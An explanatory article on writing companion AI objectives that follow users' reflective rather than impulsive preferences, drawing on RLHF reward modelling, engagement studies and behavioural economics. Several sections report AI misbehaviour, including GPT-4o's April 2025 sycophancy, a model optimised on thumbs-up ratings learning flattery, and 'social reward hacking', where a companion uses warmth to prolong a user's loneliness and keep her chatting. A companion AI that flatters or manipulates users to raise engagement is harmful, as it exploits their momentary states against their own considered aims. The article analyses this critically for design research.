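# Specifying companion AI objectives to track users' reflective rather than impulsive preferences

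## Companion AI and what it is trained to maximise

Companion AI is a conversational system that a person uses for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. Some companions are products built for this purpose, such as Replika or Character.AI, where the user talks to a named character with a personality. Others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that some people use as companions. Both kinds run on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, and the developer has trained it further so that its replies suit the people who read them.

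To train a companion AI to suit its users, a developer needs some measure of what suits them. Developers mostly take this measure from the conversation itself, using signals such as whether the user answers, how long she stays, which of two replies she picks, and whether she presses a thumbs-up button. She may judge the conversation differently the next morning. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, have begun to ask how to write an objective (what a system is built to achieve) that follows the user's later, calmer judgement.

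### How many people use companions

Survey estimates of AI companionship vary widely because surveys count different uses. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, uses "AI companionship" to cover personal advice, emotional support and role-play, and cites a 2025 global survey in which 70.5% of respondents used AI for emotional support. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites a representative survey with a narrower measure, in which 16% of US adults had used AI for social companionship.

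*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults in Britain. One in five (20.2%) had tried a companion platform. Of these, nearly a third had done so only once or twice, while 44% used one at least weekly. Among people who used any chatbot weekly, 31% used it at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, and 14% for role-play or companionship. These figures probably overstate national use because the respondents came from an online panel. In the panel, 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC.

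Younger people report more use. *Playing Games with My Heart* also cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, in which 72% had used a companion and 52% did so regularly. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people worldwide, 33% said they had an AI companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

Most of this companionship seems to take place inside general assistants. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) analyses 467 British and American adults who talk to an AI socially, for about five and a half hours a week on average. 74.9% named a general-purpose model as their companion, 19.7% a dedicated app and 5.4% an AI inside a social platform. The sample includes only social users, so it cannot show how common the habit is. For the maker of a general assistant, companionship is a side use. Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations with its model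 Claude as affective, according to figures in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. A lonely person therefore often talks to a model whose developer designed its reward mainly for other tasks. Chatbot use is also growing. 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years before, according to Pew Research Center figures in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

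People use companion AI for ordinary reasons. Among 404 regular users in a survey that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces, enjoyment and curiosity were the most common reasons, ahead of passing time, reducing stress and seeking company.

### One user, two preferences

Nora, an invented user, will serve as an example throughout. On Sunday afternoon she decides to use her companion AI to prepare for the phone calls to her sister that she keeps putting off, and to stop chatting by 11 pm each night. At midnight on Tuesday she is still chatting, and her sister has not come up.

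Nora's wish to go on chatting is an impulsive preference, something a person wants or chooses in the moment and may not stand by later. Her Sunday plan expresses a reflective preference, which is what a person wants after calm and informed consideration of her own aims. Psychologists call a condition of strong feeling, such as Nora's loneliness at midnight, a hot state, and a calm one a cold state. These terms describe her condition, whatever she wants while in it. The order in which her preferences arose doesn't determine which is reflective. If the late conversation gave Nora something that her Sunday plan had overlooked, and on Wednesday, rested and considering the whole evening, she is glad that she stayed, then staying also had her reflective support.

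The company's records are the same for both versions of Tuesday, with a long session, many messages and perhaps a thumbs-up. They contain nothing about Sunday unless Nora told the companion about her plan.

### How a response becomes more likely

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply at any point in a conversation, and training changes those probabilities. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. Developers start with a base model that has learned from a large body of text, then train it to imitate good sample replies (supervised fine-tuning). They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. When the scores come from human judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

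The human judgements come in two common forms. In a comparison, a person reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. In a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, a person marks a single reply as good or bad. Comparisons are much more common in practice. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that they are collected because people can reliably say which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves.

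No company can ask a person about each of the millions of replies that training produces. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the human judgement. The standard formula, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives each reply a score r and ties the scores to choices:

P(a person picks A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

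If two replies score the same, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. This penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen reply leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two, so confident errors receive the largest penalties. For thumbs data, the developer trains a simpler classifier that estimates the chance that a reply gets a thumbs-up.

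During reinforcement learning, the companion's model writes several replies to one message, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model, so training maximises roughly the average reward minus β times the drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Best-of-N sampling needs less compute up front because it leaves the companion's model unchanged. The model drafts N replies, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

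The single number r obscures many factors. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, along with the annotator's psychology and the design of the rating screen. Lambert also points out that the theorem used to justify a single utility number assumes stable and consistent preferences, which human raters do not have. For Nora, the most important omission is the time of the judgement. If she compared the same two replies at midnight on Tuesday and again on Wednesday afternoon, and chose differently, the formula would fit one set of scores to the first answer and another to the second, equally well. RLHF can in principle serve either preference, depending on when the developer asks her and what condition she is in.

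### Three levels of objective

A companion AI's "objective" can mean a company metric, a training reward or written instructions. Managers use the company metric to judge the product, and it often measures engagement, such as session length, messages sent or days returned. The training reward is the number that the algorithm works to increase. Written instructions describe in ordinary language how the system should behave. They include public specifications such as OpenAI's Model Spec, the hidden text a developer places before each conversation, and the guidelines annotators follow when they compare replies.

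The levels are only loosely connected. A developer cannot train directly on the number of users who come back next week, because no formula links small changes in the model's internal settings to that number. The developer instead trains on a reward that serves as a proxy for this metric, which is itself a proxy for whatever value the product has to its users. Written instructions influence behaviour when the model reads them or when they guide the people who supply the training data, but outsiders can seldom check how much. Lambert calls the path from specification to data to behaviour largely unaudited.

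Nora's Tuesday can therefore count as a success at one level and a failure at another. A company might instruct its companion to respect users' plans, reward it for replies that users answer, and judge the product by how long they spend with it. Reminding Nora at eleven would follow the instruction, but asking her an interesting question would do better on both the reward and the metric.

### Training for engagement

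Chai Research, which runs an app where users chat with characters, published an early and frank account of optimising for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) assumed that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often. They replaced human annotators with labels taken from the app's logs. In the simplest scheme, every reply that the user answered counted as engaging, and the last reply before the user left counted as unengaging. They trained a reward model to predict these labels, and the app used it to choose the best of four draft replies, a method called best-of-N sampling. They did not use reinforcement learning at this stage.

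The scheme raised average conversation length by about 51% when the reward model had 12 million examples to learn from, and the best result across the experiments was about 70%. In a separate test over thirty days, Irvine and colleagues compared three training labels with the same chatbot running without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active at day 30 |
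|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The training label that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing users back. A model trained to avoid replies that led users to ask for a different one retained more users, although their conversations hardly grew longer. Such a request is closer to an expressed complaint than leaving is. Conversation length and retention are both measures of engagement, yet they favour different replies. Conversation length also depends on things that have little to do with quality. An artificial delay of one second per reply shortened conversations by 3%, and a delay of two seconds shortened them by 6%.

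The simplest label marks the last reply in a conversation as a failure. At 10:55 the companion helps Nora keep her Sunday rule by suggesting that she write down her first sentence to her sister and go to bed. She does, which ends the conversation, so the reply enters the training data as a failure. A reply gets the same label whether the user left because she was bored or because she had what she came for.

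Meta has pursued the same aim on a far larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, March 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and defines the goal as improving engagement breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of periods in the measurement window in which a user engages at all, averaged over users, so it rises if Nora comes back on seven nights instead of five. Depth is the total engagement per user, counting only users who engaged. If that total counts time or messages, depth rises when Nora stays until midnight.

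For each version, the team sampled recent conversations, and trained annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. The team trained a reward model on these rankings using the Bradley–Terry formula. It then fine-tuned the chat model on its own best-scoring replies, made small corrections for safety and style, and applied reinforcement learning against the reward model. Finally, an A/B test gave randomly chosen users the new version for a week while others kept the old one. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

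These randomised comparisons on a live product are strong evidence that a company can train a companion so that people use it more, but weak evidence about what users gained. Nie and colleagues also tracked refusals, preachy tone and obedience to the character's description, and several of these improved (violations of character instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% of replies). The paper does not report how users judged the extra time afterwards. The main reward came from annotators' estimates of what would engage somebody else, not from users. People differ so much on this judgement that the trained reward models matched a single randomly chosen annotator only about 60% of the time, and about 71% to 73% of the time where three annotators had all agreed.

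Version 12 scored well on the reward model but failed to improve engagement. The reward model preferred it to its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, compared with the usual 50 to 65%, but in the A/B test engagement breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Training had pushed the model toward outputs for which the reward model's scores no longer tracked real engagement, and the team afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning. Meta found this problem because the A/B test measured engagement directly, but the test would not have revealed a gap between engagement and what users would endorse on reflection, because nobody measured the latter.

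Nie and colleagues at Meta also tried rewards based on what users do, such as replying within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up. They found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so a model trained on this signal learns to favour flattery. The signal also rewarded long answers over clarifying questions. They concluded that such signals should not be used directly in reinforcement learning, and used them only to choose training examples.

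### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's hidden instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

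OpenAI's explanation centres on the reward, to which the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. The case doesn't show which change caused the sycophancy, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have played a part.

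Before launch, OpenAI's evaluations on prepared questions looked good, and users who tried the new model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it based on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. Asking people at the time whether they like a reply is a poor way to detect flattery, because flattery works by pleasing them. Written instructions did not prevent the sycophancy either. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, but the reward pushed the model towards it.

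In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. The value of that promise depends on how the company measures long-term satisfaction.

### Alignment myopia and socioaffective alignment

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call the general problem "alignment myopia", meaning a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. They challenge the assumption behind ratings and comparisons that the replies people like best now are also the ones that do them good in the long run. Ratings reflect the comfort, relief and sense of competence that users feel at once, but miss a slow loss of patience with other people or of the habit of settling one's own quarrels. The researchers base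 their argument on a review of other people's studies, in which the findings on companions are mixed, and they do not blame current training methods alone.

Waiting longer before measuring may not cure the myopia. Denton and colleagues draw this lesson from recommender systems, which choose what a social media feed or video site shows next. Platforms first optimised these for clicks and likes, noticed that clicks diverged from users' longer-term interests, and moved to "long-term value", which they mostly measured as retention. Retention still measures use, so if Nora breaks her rule every night for thirty nights, she counts as perfectly retained. Diaries and panels that follow people for months give better evidence, but they scale poorly, their results are hard to trace to particular replies, and those results usually arrive after the model has shipped. Denton and colleagues argue that a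 developer has to find out where short-term and long-term aims conflict and say openly how it balances them. They do not propose replacing immediate preferences with one fixed idea of what is good for people, which would invite the charge of paternalism.

In an earlier paper, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) trace the difficulty to the relationship itself. They observe that alignment research usually treats a person's goals as fixed in advance and independent of the system that serves them. That assumption fails for a companion, which remembers, adapts and becomes hard to replace. The user comes to see the exchange as a relationship, whatever may go on inside the machine, and the relationship changes what she wants and how she judges what she gets. "Socioaffective alignment" means aligning a system with human goals while accounting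 for this mutual influence.

The corresponding failure is "social reward hacking". In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean. In social reward hacking, an AI uses warmth, flattery or signs of attachment to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that increase short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm the user's long-term well-being. Kirk and colleagues stress that this can happen without anyone intending it. A model that is rewarded when Nora stays could drift towards replies that make leaving feel unkind, possibly without her or the developer noticing.

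The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If the only problem is when feedback is collected, a developer can ask Nora again on Wednesday, or a month later. If the companion also changes her standards, her later approval may partly result from the influence being examined. Kirk and colleagues support this second concern mainly with established psychology and users' own reports, and they note that there has so far been surprisingly little empirical study of how AI systems affect people's preferences.

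## How hot and cold states change what people want

Nora planned on Sunday to stop chatting at eleven, but on Tuesday she was still chatting at midnight. Her feelings may have changed since Sunday, chatting may have tempted her more once the pleasure was immediate, or she may have been following a routine. To make the companion respect her plan, a developer would need a different remedy for each cause.

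### Visceral states

*Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) gives the best-known account of how feelings change choices. Loewenstein groups hunger, thirst, sexual desire, moods, emotions, physical pain and drug craving as "visceral factors". Each feels good or bad in itself (usually bad) and changes how much a person wants particular things. For example, hunger is unpleasant and makes food more attractive. Anger is also usually unpleasant, and it makes aggression more appealing.

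A taste is a stored memory of what one likes and changes slowly, through experience and reflection, whereas a visceral factor can rise and fall within hours and leave no lasting change. Nora's fondness for her companion's jokes is a taste, while her loneliness at midnight is a visceral factor if it counts as an emotion in Loewenstein's sense.

Strong visceral factors, such as hunger, anger and pain, narrow people's attention. A hungry person gives up other things for food and becomes impatient to get it, but is no more impatient than usual for money. People in these states also tend to become more selfish.

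Loewenstein does not treat these effects as irrational in themselves. Someone who feels slightly sleepy and goes home early has made a sensible choice. At middling intensities people struggle with themselves, for example by putting the alarm clock across the room. At the extreme they hardly decide at all, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel. Loewenstein's first proposition is that the more intense a visceral factor becomes, the more the value people place on something in practice differs from the value they think it should have.

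Suppose that when Nora is calm, she values an hour of late chat at 5. When she is lonely, the chat does her more good, and she would value it at 6. The tiredness it causes tomorrow will be a harm of 7 on the same scale, so by her own standards she should stop. But her loneliness makes her act as if the chat were worth 9, and she stays. The rise from 5 to 6 reflects a real need, which an objective would miss if it ignored everything she wanted at midnight.

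### The hot-cold empathy gap

People in one state tend to mispredict what they will want in the other. People in a cold state underestimate how strongly a visceral factor will affect them later. Loewenstein cites a 1984 study in which Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority said they would rather not, but most changed their minds once labour began to hurt, and none did before then. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds, so having felt the pain once did not prevent the error.

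In the hot-to-cold direction, a present feeling influences decisions about a time when it will have passed, as when people shop for the week while hungry. Loewenstein proposes that people also gradually forget how strongly a visceral factor influenced them, and so become puzzled by their own past behaviour. On Wednesday, Nora may judge her behaviour on Tuesday night too harshly because she no longer remembers how lonely she was.

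*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) tested both directions with snacks. The researchers offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack, either fruit or junk food such as crisps and chocolate bars, to arrive in a week at a stated time of day. Some employees chose just after lunch, when most people are full, and others late in the afternoon, when most are hungry. The delivery time varied in the same way, which made four groups of 50. A week later the researchers came back and let everyone choose again, without mentioning the first choice.

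| State when choosing ahead | State at delivery | Chose junk food a week ahead | Chose junk food on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 54% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

The empathy gap appears when two groups face the same future but choose in different states. When the food would be delivered at a time they would be hungry, 54% of full people chose junk food, compared with 78% of hungry people, a cold-to-hot gap of 24 points. When it would be delivered at a time they would be full, 44% of hungry people chose junk food, compared with 26% of full people, a hot-to-cold gap of 18 points. Both groups allowed for their future state, but not enough. Hungry people chose junk food 34 points more often for a hungry time than for a full one, and full people chose it 28 points more often.

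Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day rather than measuring it, and people may also be more tired or bored late in the afternoon. They also did not ask participants afterwards which snack they were glad to have eaten, so the results show that wants change with state, but not which choice served people better.

Every group also chose more junk food on the day than it had planned to, including the people who were full both times. Of the 99 people who had planned to eat fruit, 70 switched to junk food, while only 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. An empathy gap cannot explain this shift in the groups whose hunger was the same both times, since they could predict their later appetite from their present one. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the shift to the snack being available immediately.

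### Present bias and the midnight calculation

Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to what happens now relative to everything later. *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Laibson, 2010) illustrates it with a choice between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour. A present-biased person may choose the shorter massage now, yet prefer the longer one if both are delayed by a week.

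The usual formula for the value of a course of action is:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is what the person gains or loses now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the gains and losses in later periods. The factor δ is the ordinary discount factor, which reduces the weight on each further period by the same proportion. The factor β applies equally to all later periods, and a β below 1 produces present bias.

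Suppose that chatting past midnight gives Nora pleasure worth 5 at the time and tiredness worth −7 the next day, with β = 0.6 and δ = 1. At noon both lie in the future, so staying up is worth 0.6 × (5 − 7) = −1.2, and she plans to stop. At midnight the pleasure is immediate and only the tiredness is discounted, so continuing is worth 5 − 0.6 × 7 = 0.8, and she stays. Her preference reverses even though her feelings about the chat and the tiredness haven't changed.

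A β of 0.6 is a stronger bias than average. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, by Cheung, Tymula and Wang, pooled 86 studies and estimated β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.86). Nora's plan fails only if her β is below 5/7, about 0.71. At 0.75, continuing would be worth 5 − 5.25 = −0.25, so she would go to bed. An average person would still break the plan if the next day's loss were 6, because 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. In general, present bias defeats a plan when the later loss is between 5 and 5/β. It therefore explains lapses in which the later loss is only a little larger than the immediate benefit. If a user repeatedly stays up despite ruinous consequences, either their β is extremely low or something other than present bias is involved.

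Loewenstein had already argued that timing explains too little of people's impulsiveness. Any reward can be immediate, but people are impulsive mostly about food, sex, drugs and anger. Cues also affect impulsiveness when the delay stays the same, which is why biscuit shops blow baking smells into shopping malls. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children waiting for a better treat held out longer when they imagined chocolate bars as little brown logs. The snack experiment suggests that both accounts are partly right, since hunger and immediacy each made people more likely to choose junk food.

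### Planner and doer

Economists have also described self-control as a conflict inside one person. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) models a person as one planner and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer controls what happens in its own period and cares only about satisfaction then, while the planner cares about all the periods together. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) describes the doer as "myopic".

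The planner can control the doers by imposing rules that remove options, such as a ban on borrowing, or by changing what they enjoy, for instance through guilt. In the model, guilt restrains a doer only by making the activity less pleasant. Nora's companion enforces a rule if it locks at eleven. If it instead makes her feel guilty at half past eleven and she stays anyway, she enjoys the evening less and is just as tired the next day.

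The planner-doer model does not explain why Nora might keep her rule on Monday and break it on Tuesday. *Unfinished business* (2020), a later paper on the framework, notes that the 1981 version did not yet model temptation.

### Cues that tip a person into a hot mode

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) model drug addiction as a person switching between two modes. In the cold mode she chooses what she prefers, taking the future into account, while in the hot mode she takes the drug regardless of her preferences. Cues linked to past use, such as a place or a smell, can trigger the hot mode, and each use makes her more sensitive to them. She knows this and plans around it, for example by avoiding parties.

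The model has a simple equation for trying to abstain. Let p be the chance that a cue tips her into the hot mode, u the value of her evening without the drug, and b the extra pleasure of using it. Let V₋ be the value of her future if she becomes less addicted, and V₊ its value if she becomes more addicted. Trying to abstain is then worth:

u + p(b + δV₊) + (1 − p)δV₋

Using on purpose is worth u + b + δV₊. In the cold mode, she chooses to use only when the immediate pleasure b outweighs the harm to her future, δ(V₋ − V₊). Otherwise she tries to abstain but fails with probability p, in which case drinking is a mistake rather than a choice.

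Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, explain that a person in Loewenstein's hot state still pursues what she values at that moment, but her values are distorted. By contrast, in their own hot mode, her actions no longer follow her preferences. They also reject Loewenstein's view that addiction requires people to misunderstand themselves.

Bernheim and Rangel's evidence includes American smokers in 2000. Of these, 70% wanted to quit, 41% stopped for at least a day and 4.7% stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. Present bias could produce a similar pattern, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that consumption data alone cannot show how often people make mistakes. They suggest comparing what people intend with what they then do. For Nora, this would mean recording the Sunday plan as well as the Tuesday session.

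### Why the cause matters for design

If present bias keeps Nora up, she needs a way to commit herself in advance. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* shows that present-biased people have a motive to restrict their own later choices. Its example is an asset that its owner can sell only by starting the sale one period ahead. A companion could copy this by letting Nora change her bedtime limit whenever she likes, with each change taking effect the next day. Continuing wins by only 0.8 in the midnight example, so an immediate nuisance worth more than that would also send her to bed. A nuisance that arrives tomorrow would have to be larger because she discounts it, raising tomorrow's total from 7 to more than 8.33.

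Extra costs do much less to deter someone in a hot mode. Bernheim and Rangel argue that "sin taxes" on addictive goods can do harm, since they barely reduce compulsive use and charge people for lapses they could not prevent. They favour removing cues, such as by restricting advertising, and adding counter-cues, such as the disturbing pictures that Canada and Brazil require on cigarette packs. They also suggest filling drug prescriptions the day after they are ordered, so that only people who plan ahead can get the drug. For Nora, a late notification from her companion is an obvious cue to remove. A next-day rule guards against both present bias and hot states, so it is a reasonable first choice for a developer who cannot tell them apart.

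Habit can keep Nora up even without strong feeling or a tempting offer. *A Visceral Account of Addiction* describes a theory by Herrnstein and Prelec in which addiction grows like a bad habit because people don't notice a gradual decline. If Nora has opened the app at ten every night for a year, she may never have decided to. A monthly record of her hours on the app would address this more directly than a warning about tomorrow's tiredness. Shefrin and Thaler observe that keeping track of an unwanted activity is often enough to reduce it. She could also break the routine by doing something else at ten.

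The cause also affects when a developer should ask Nora for her preferences. If present bias is the whole problem, she can say at midnight what she wants for next Tuesday, because next Tuesday is not immediate. If loneliness is the problem, her answer about next week will reflect tonight's loneliness, just as the hungry employees' choices reflected their hunger. Asking her at noon avoids that error but risks the opposite one, because she may then underestimate how much she will want company. Whether her calm preference should prevail is a separate question from how accurately she predicts what she will want.

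### Loneliness, grief and sexual arousal

These theories and experiments concern food, drugs, pain and money, so applying them to companion AI is an inference. Sexual arousal fits them best. Loewenstein lists sexual desire as a visceral factor, and it rises and fades quickly. Read and van Leeuwen cite work in which male undergraduates underestimated its effect on their behaviour. A user who buys a year's subscription during an erotic role-play is making the decision while aroused, but will spend most of that year in a cold state. A delay before the purchase takes effect would let the arousal pass.

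The distinction between hot and cold states fits loneliness less well than hunger. Hunger ends with a meal, but loneliness can last for months, and a user who is lonely at midnight may still be lonely at noon. The developer then can't learn what she wants in a cold state, only in a milder hot one. Delay is also harder on a lonely user than on someone who wants a snack, because she spends the wait alone.

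Grief often comes in waves, and a song or an anniversary can start one, much like the cues that trigger hot states in Bernheim and Rangel's model. But a widower may want to grieve, even when he is calm. Removing every reminder of his wife would then work against his reflective preference. He may also forget how bad the worst nights were, and so underestimate how much a conversation helped him.

The claim that a cue can override preference entirely has less support for conversation than for drugs. Bernheim and Rangel base their hot mode on findings that addictive drugs act directly on the brain's system for forecasting pleasure, so that cues lead people to expect far more pleasure than the drug delivers. With ordinary goods, the forecast stays roughly in line with the experience, and a conversation puts no chemical into the brain. Unwanted use can still occur without a drug, and *Picoeconomics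 of Addiction* (2018) lists internet gambling, internet pornography and absorption in the internet itself among unwanted behaviours.

Hot states don't always make people selfish or short-sighted. Pennesi models a person as a hot self and a cold self, and gives the example of a picture of a starving child, which arouses a more generous self and prompts a donation. Loewenstein's result about selfishness comes from states such as hunger, pain and craving. A tender conversation at midnight might finally move Nora to write to her sister.

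Hot states could matter more with companions than with snacks. A companion's replies depend on what Nora writes, including signs of loneliness, and can make her calmer or more upset, whereas a chocolate bar is the same whether or not the buyer is hungry. Social reward hacking could therefore include replies that prolong her loneliness, because she stays longer when she is lonely.

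## Choosing which preferences the objective should serve

Even a developer who knows why Nora stayed up can't say whether the companion should have helped her continue or stop without deciding which of her preferences the objective should follow. The developer has to decide this before choosing any data or training method, because it determines whether a signal such as a thumbs-up or a bedtime setting is a good proxy. Otherwise, the developer will end up optimizing whatever is easiest to measure.

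### Five candidate targets

The advance plan is what Nora says she wants before the evening starts. The later endorsement is what she approves of when she looks back. The informed preference is what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. The stable preference is what she wants both when she is calm and when she is lonely. Measured wellbeing is how well her life is going by a measure such as a daily questionnaire on mood and sleep, regardless of what she prefers.

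On many evenings all five would coincide, but they differ once we add a few details about Tuesday. Nora chats until half past twelve. On Wednesday she is glad she spent the half hour after eleven talking through a bad day at work, but she regrets the hour that followed. She wants to rehearse the calls because she thinks her sister is angry with her, but her sister is hoping to hear from her. The calls also stir up old grief, and Nora's questionnaire scores fall for two days after each one, but she thinks the calls are worth it.

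| Target | Nora's case | What the companion would do on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Advance plan | Prepare for the calls and stop at eleven | Bring up her sister early and wind down at eleven |
| Later endorsement | Glad of half an hour, sorry about the rest | Keep talking until half past eleven, then wind down |
| Informed preference | Would know that her sister isn't angry | Encourage her to ring that evening without rehearsing |
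| Stable preference | Always wants to be back in touch, but changes her mind about bedtime | Bring up her sister, with no guidance on when to stop |
| Measured wellbeing | Scores rise with sleep and fall after calls | Wind down by eleven and leave her sister out of it |

Nora's plans and later endorsements are fallible evidence of her reflective preference, since she can plan carelessly or look back in a bad mood. Her informed preference is what she would prefer if her reflection were fully informed. Measured wellbeing isn't a preference.

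### Wanting to have a desire

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* is the usual source for the idea that some of a person's wants represent her better than others. Other animals have desires too, but Frankfurt thought only humans also want to have or not have particular desires, as the summary *Frankfurt's Theory* explains. Nora's desire to keep chatting is a first-order desire, and a wish not to have that desire would be a second-order desire.

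Frankfurt's best-known example is an unwilling addict, who takes a drug because he craves it but wants not to act on the craving. Scanlon describes the addict as suffering from a kind of internal unfreedom. Frankfurt contrasts people who care which of their desires they act on with a "wanton", who follows immediate desires without reflecting on them.

Serving reflective preferences appeals to developers because each user's own standards determine how her wants are ranked, so the company doesn't have to judge whether late-night use is good or bad. Two users may send the same number of messages after midnight, but one may be content with the habit while the other wishes it had less hold on her.

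But a second-order desire is still only a desire, and it isn't obvious why it should have more authority than the wants it judges. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same question. Second-order desires can also conflict with each other. Nora may wish she were more disciplined and also wish she lived less by the clock. Greenspan describes Frankfurt's later answer, in which a person resolves such conflicts by identifying wholeheartedly with one side. That helps with users who have made up their minds but gives the developer little guidance about the rest. Scanlon points to another possibility, that a desire belongs to someone because of its role in her life and its relation to her other desires. Nora's years of worrying about her sister would then be better evidence of what she wants than one sentence typed into a settings page.

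### The informed adviser

Second-order desires don't correct factual mistakes. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, so milk would make him worse, while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines a "Lonnie-Plus", who reasons without error and has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie and his surroundings. For Railton, Lonnie's good is roughly what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he had to take Lonnie's place.

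Lonnie-Plus advises Lonnie instead of choosing for himself because the two have different needs. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up the times. A fully informed version of that person would not want to look them up, because he would already know them. The adviser also takes the person's current feelings as given. Lonnie-Plus knows how little Lonnie will enjoy clear fluids, and an adviser to Nora would consider her loneliness on Tuesday night.

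Railton noted that giving someone new information, or merely asking her to reflect, can alter the psychology one set out to measure. If the companion shows Nora her total hours for the year and then asks what she wants, it learns what she wants just after a shock. Railton concluded that the theory needs an account of such disturbances, and that people should be cautious in attributing interests to others until it has one.

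Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. His main argument, as crazy88 and the co-author present it, starts from the claims that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Suppose Nora must choose between a life in which the companion is her main confidant and one that she builds around her family. Her adviser would have to live both. The adviser could live each in turn, losing all memory of the first before starting the second, and recover both sets of memories at the end. Sobel replies that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, so the adviser may still misjudge it, and that the procedure might drive the adviser mad.

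Sobel also objects that a person's outlook changes over time, so Nora has many possible advisers, who may disagree. He adds that an adviser used to perfect knowledge might think a limited human life hardly worth living.

One response replaces the single adviser with a parliament of several simulated versions of Nora, each developed along a different path, who would vote and bargain. This would let the disagreeing advisers reach a decision and remove the need for the amnesia, but crazy88 and the co-author concede that no member could compare her own life with all the others. *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of replies to Sobel, quotes another response, Mark Murphy's suggestion that a theory requiring less information might escape the objection.

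A modest requirement is enough for most of a companion's decisions. Nora has had many early and late nights and can compare them from memory. Sobel's objection still applies to larger choices, such as whether to let a companion take the place of a partner, because a developer has no good basis for claiming to know what an informed Nora would want in those cases.

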